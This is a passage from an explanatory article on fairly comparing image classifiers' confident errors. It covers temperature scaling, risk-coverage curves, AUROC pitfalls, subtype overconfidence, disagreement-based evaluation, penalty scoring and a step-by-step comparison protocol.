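Comparing the models at equal coverage solves this problem. If each must answer 8,000 of the images, A will make about 80 errors and B about 3,200. The contest's requirement on clean pictures has a similar effect, since B could not pass it by abstaining. Another solution is to divide the errors by the number the models' confidences predict, as in the standardised discovery ratio. That ratio is 1 for both models, which correctly shows that neither is overconfident but does not show which is more useful.

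### Changing confidence without changing answers

A model's rank by its confident errors also depends on the scale of its logits. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T after training, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled images not used in training.

If a two-class model's logits differ by 6, its confidence is 0.998. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 halves the difference to 3 and lowers the confidence to 0.953. If the answer is wrong, it counts as a confident error at a threshold of 0.99 before scaling but not afterwards. Rescaling only one of two models can therefore change which has more confident errors without changing any of their answers.

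With two classes, rescaling at least keeps one model's errors in the same order, because a larger gap always means higher confidence. With more classes, it can reorder them. Suppose a ten-class model makes two errors:

| Error | Lead over the other classes | Confidence | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 over one class, 30 over the other eight | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| Second | 8 over all nine | 0.997 | 0.858 |

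When the logits are halved, the first error replaces the second at the top of the list. This happens because all nine alternatives to the second answer then get a noticeable share of the probability, whereas the first answer has only one serious alternative.

Rounding can also make the order at the top of the ranking arbitrary. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found that 32-bit arithmetic rounded its confidence to exactly 1 on 81.8 per cent of the images. Any errors among these images tie for most confident, so the one ranked first may just be the one that comes first in the file. They recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic or rescaling the logits beforehand.

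### Risk and coverage

Jaeger and colleagues wanted to compare ways of detecting a classifier's failures, and they used scores that take every answer into account. Coverage is the share of images on which the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those images. To draw a risk–coverage curve:

1. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
2. Keep only the most confident answer and record the error rate, which is 0 or 1.
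3. Add the next answer, and record the error rate again.
4. Continue until the model answers every image, when the risk equals its ordinary error rate.

The area under this curve is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

A second score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance. Models A and B both score 0.5 because each gives all its answers the same confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's confidence can therefore be useless for deciding which answers to check.

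The scores can disagree even when two models have the same accuracy. Suppose models P and Q each answer ten images and get two wrong:

| Model | Places of the errors, from most to least confident | Risk at 80% coverage | Average risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st and 10th | 12.5% | 30.3% | 0.50 |
| Q | 4th and 5th | 25% | 19.4% | 0.38 |

P's most confident answer is wrong, and an error in first place counts at every level of coverage, so P has the higher average risk. But a user who needs eight answers should choose P, which gets only one of its top eight wrong. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve as the main score but accept that some uses call for the risk at a particular coverage. Someone who already knows what share of the answers a person can check should use the risk at the matching coverage.

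### Each model has its own errors

AUROC has another weakness when the models make different errors. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and has an AUROC of 0.80. A change in training then makes it misclassify another 100 images, all with very low confidence. If the original errors keep the same confidence relative to the right answers, the AUROC rises to 0.90, although the model is now wrong twice as often. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, each model's errors in effect create a separate test set, which can be easier for a worse model.

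They found a real example on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, a method that learns to estimate the probability of the true class, had the highest AUROC of these three:

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 75.1% | 0.874 | 7.0% |
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 0.889 | 7.3% |
| Softmax averaged over 50 runs with random units switched off | 75.5% | 0.875 | 6.7% |

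Averaging over many runs ranked the answers less well than ConfidNet did, but it prevented enough errors to give a lower average risk. Jaeger and colleagues tested published methods on six image collections and several kinds of changed test images, and none consistently did better than plain softmax confidence.

A gallery of errors has the same problem as AUROC. If one model's worst mistakes are on blurry photographs of birds and another's are on clear photographs of buses, the second model looks worse. The gallery would not show whether the first model classified the same buses correctly by only a narrow margin.

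### Chance, selection and stories

Besides reporting these scores, Jaeger and colleagues showed the three most confident wrong answers for each kind of CIFAR-100 test and, where right answers were possible, the three least confident right answers. A fixed rule like this prevents authors from choosing pictures that suit their argument. But three pictures cannot represent the roughly 2,200 errors the softmax model made on the ordinary test images.

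Several of the confident errors were on ambiguous pictures, where the label may be at fault. Some CIFAR-100 images showed both fish and people, and both are valid categories. In another collection, one picture showed a bird in front of a monitor and another showed a woman wearing a scarf over a poncho.

The explanations are less certain than the scores. The model gave two raccoon pictures low confidence even though the animals' faces were visible. Jaeger and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relies on something else, perhaps the background. That is plausible, but CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the faces may have been too small for the model to use.

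When authors pick the pictures themselves, they can make almost any pattern appear. Suppose a model makes 50 confident errors, 10 of them on pictures with water in the background. An author who suspects that water is the cause could choose six pictures for a gallery, all with water. A random choice of six would all have water about once in 76,000 tries. The author could do this honestly, because the water pictures would look like the clearest examples to someone who already suspected water.

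The top of the list also depends on the size of the test set. If a model is wrong with at least 99 per cent confidence on one image in 1,000, a set of 1,000 images will contain no such error about 37 per cent of the time. A set of 50,000 should contain about 50, and the worst of those will probably look worse than anything in the smaller set. Even with test sets of equal size, small counts vary a lot. If two equally good models each make four such errors on average, and the errors are independent, their counts will differ by four or more about one time in five.

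### Overconfidence on unfamiliar subtypes

The choice of test images can affect results more than chance does. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog" from some subtypes, then tested them on subtypes absent from training. Their largest test covered 25 ImageNet categories, with 383 subtypes in the training set and 3,872 new ones in the test set.

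| Network | Accuracy, familiar subtypes | Accuracy, new subtypes | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7% | 51.3% | 82.8% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.3% | 61.3% | 95.4% | 86.7% |

Average confidence was close to accuracy on familiar subtypes. On new subtypes, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, but confidence fell by only about 10. Testing only on familiar subtypes would have missed nearly all of this overconfidence.

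The results also resemble the example of models A and B, except that these networks are badly calibrated. ConvNeXt-T was the most accurate of the three on new subtypes and also the most overconfident. A list of confident errors might well make it look worse than AlexNet, even though it got 39 per cent of these images wrong and AlexNet got 49 per cent wrong. Average confidence does not determine how many errors each network made above a given threshold, so the actual lists may not have this effect.

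Su and colleagues then tested whether confidence stays this high regardless of what causes accuracy to fall. They damaged pictures of familiar subtypes with noise, blur and similar effects until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the new subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the damaged pictures and by 9.9 points on the new subtypes. A robustness test that uses only damaged pictures would therefore understate how confidently a model can fail on clear pictures of new subtypes.

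Temperature scaling helped only partly. With a temperature fitted on familiar subtypes, ResNet-50's calibration error on new subtypes fell from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet, and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. A temperature fitted on the new subtypes closed most of the gap, but to apply it, a user would have to know which images were new.

Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the image groups and by 0.05 on iNaturalist. Su and colleagues argue that rescaling cannot repair this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Their argument holds for any adjustment that keeps the order, but dividing the logits can change the order when there are more than two classes, although the new order may not be better.

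Categories with few subtypes in the training set had the most overconfident errors, while "dog", which had 117 subtypes, was well calibrated. To test whether variety was the cause, Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category fixed. The difference in calibration error between new and familiar subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points. So if two models trained on different images produce different galleries of confident errors, their training sets may explain the difference better than their network designs.

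These networks started from random weights. When Su and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, the difference fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. They did not test large models that match images with text, which might do better still.

### Comparing models where they disagree

Showing both models the same images avoids the problem that each has its own list of errors. If both give the same answer to an image, that image cannot affect the difference in their accuracy, so only disagreements need labels. Suppose two models classify the same 10,000 images and disagree on 600:

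| Outcome on the 600 disagreements | Images |
|---|---|
| Only the first model is right | 250 |
| Only the second model is right | 200 |
| Both are wrong, with different answers | 150 |

The first model classifies 50 more images correctly, a difference of half a percentage point, and a person has to label only 600 images to measure it. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 250 to 200 would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

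A maximum discrepancy competition searches a large unlabelled collection for the images on which two models' answers differ most. "Husky" and "airliner", for example, differ more than "husky" and "malamute". People then label only a small number of these images for each pair of models. If each image has one correct class, at least one of the two models must be wrong on every image. The competition combines the results from all the pairs into a ranking.

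The same idea can reveal confident errors without labels. If one model gives "husky" a probability of 0.95 and another gives "airliner" 0.95, at least one has made a confident error, again assuming the image has only one correct class. A person is needed only to determine which predictions are wrong.

However, comparing two models by their disagreements misses the errors they share. If both learned from the same mislabelled photographs, they may make the same confident mistake. The images on which they disagree most sharply are also unusual by design, so the model that does better on them may not be more accurate on ordinary images.

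Error consistency measures how far two models fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose that the models in the example above are 90.5 and 90 per cent accurate. They agree on all but 450 images, so the observed agreement is 0.955. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.905 × 0.9 + 0.095 × 0.1 = 0.824. The error consistency is therefore (0.955 − 0.824)/(1 − 0.824), or about 0.74. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the models fail on the same images.

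Comparing two galleries picture by picture can be misleading when the value is low, because each model probably fails on images that the other gets right. Even when the value is high, one model's mistakes may be more serious than the other's, because the measure ignores which wrong class each model chose and how confident it was.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Instead of listing confident errors, a test can make them expensive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses p points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's probability of being right is c, the average result of answering is:

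expected points = c − (1 − c) × p

Answering pays when this is above zero, which means that c/(1 − c) must be greater than p. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test should therefore set:

p = t / (1 − t)

A threshold t of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.9 gives 9, and a threshold of 0.99 gives 99. An exam that deducts a quarter point for a wrong answer to a five-option question sets t at 0.2, the chance of guessing correctly. The bird-or-bicycle contest is close to the case where t approaches 1, since no number of right answers could make up for one confident error.

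With a penalty of 9, model A scores 9,900 − 9 × 100 = 9,000 points. Model B would lose 30,000 points by answering everything, so it should abstain and score zero. If the penalty rises above 99, A should abstain too, and the two models tie. B never beats A at any penalty, as long as both abstain when answering would not raise their scores. This scoring therefore penalizes confident errors without rewarding a model for knowing little.

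This scoring rule also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.99 but is right only 90 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 19 points, the model will answer and lose an average of one point per question. An underconfident model misses points by abstaining on questions it would usually get right.

Many tests of language models give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Some recent tests deduct points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. For a fair comparison, the instructions should state the penalty, because a model with a confidence of 0.8 should answer if the break-even confidence is 0.5 but abstain if it is 0.9. Even then, a model may score low because it knows little, misjudges what it knows, or ignores the stated penalty.

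Cross-entropy penalises confident errors without a threshold. With two classes, it averages 0.056 for A and 0.673 for B, so A does clearly better. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averages 0.020 for A and 0.480 for B. A model gets the best expected result on either score by reporting its true probabilities. The two scores differ most on extreme errors, because the loss from a single mistake is unbounded under cross-entropy but at most 2 under the Brier score.

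### A protocol for comparing errors

Looking at pictures can still reveal causes that no score would suggest. A fair comparison of two models' confident errors could go as follows:

1. Before looking at any errors, choose the test images, the coverage, the number of pictures to show and the rule for selecting them.
2. Fit a temperature for each model on the same held-out images, and compute the confidences in 64-bit arithmetic.
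3. Run both models on the same test images and keep an equal share of each model's answers, such as the most confident 80 per cent.
4. Report how many of those answers are wrong and how many errors the confidences predict, along with the full risk–coverage curves. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the images to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. For each model, show its ten most confident errors and ten drawn at random from its other errors in the retained share. Print both models' answers and confidences under every picture.
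6. Ask at least three people to label the pictures without seeing either model's answer, and count the pictures they disagree on separately. Have them check a random sample of supposedly correct answers too, because wrong labels can hide errors as well as create them.
7. Write down a suspected cause for each group of errors, then test it on new pictures that differ only in that respect.
8. Repeat the comparison on subtypes that neither model saw in training. If the claim is about a network design, also retrain each design several times on the same images.
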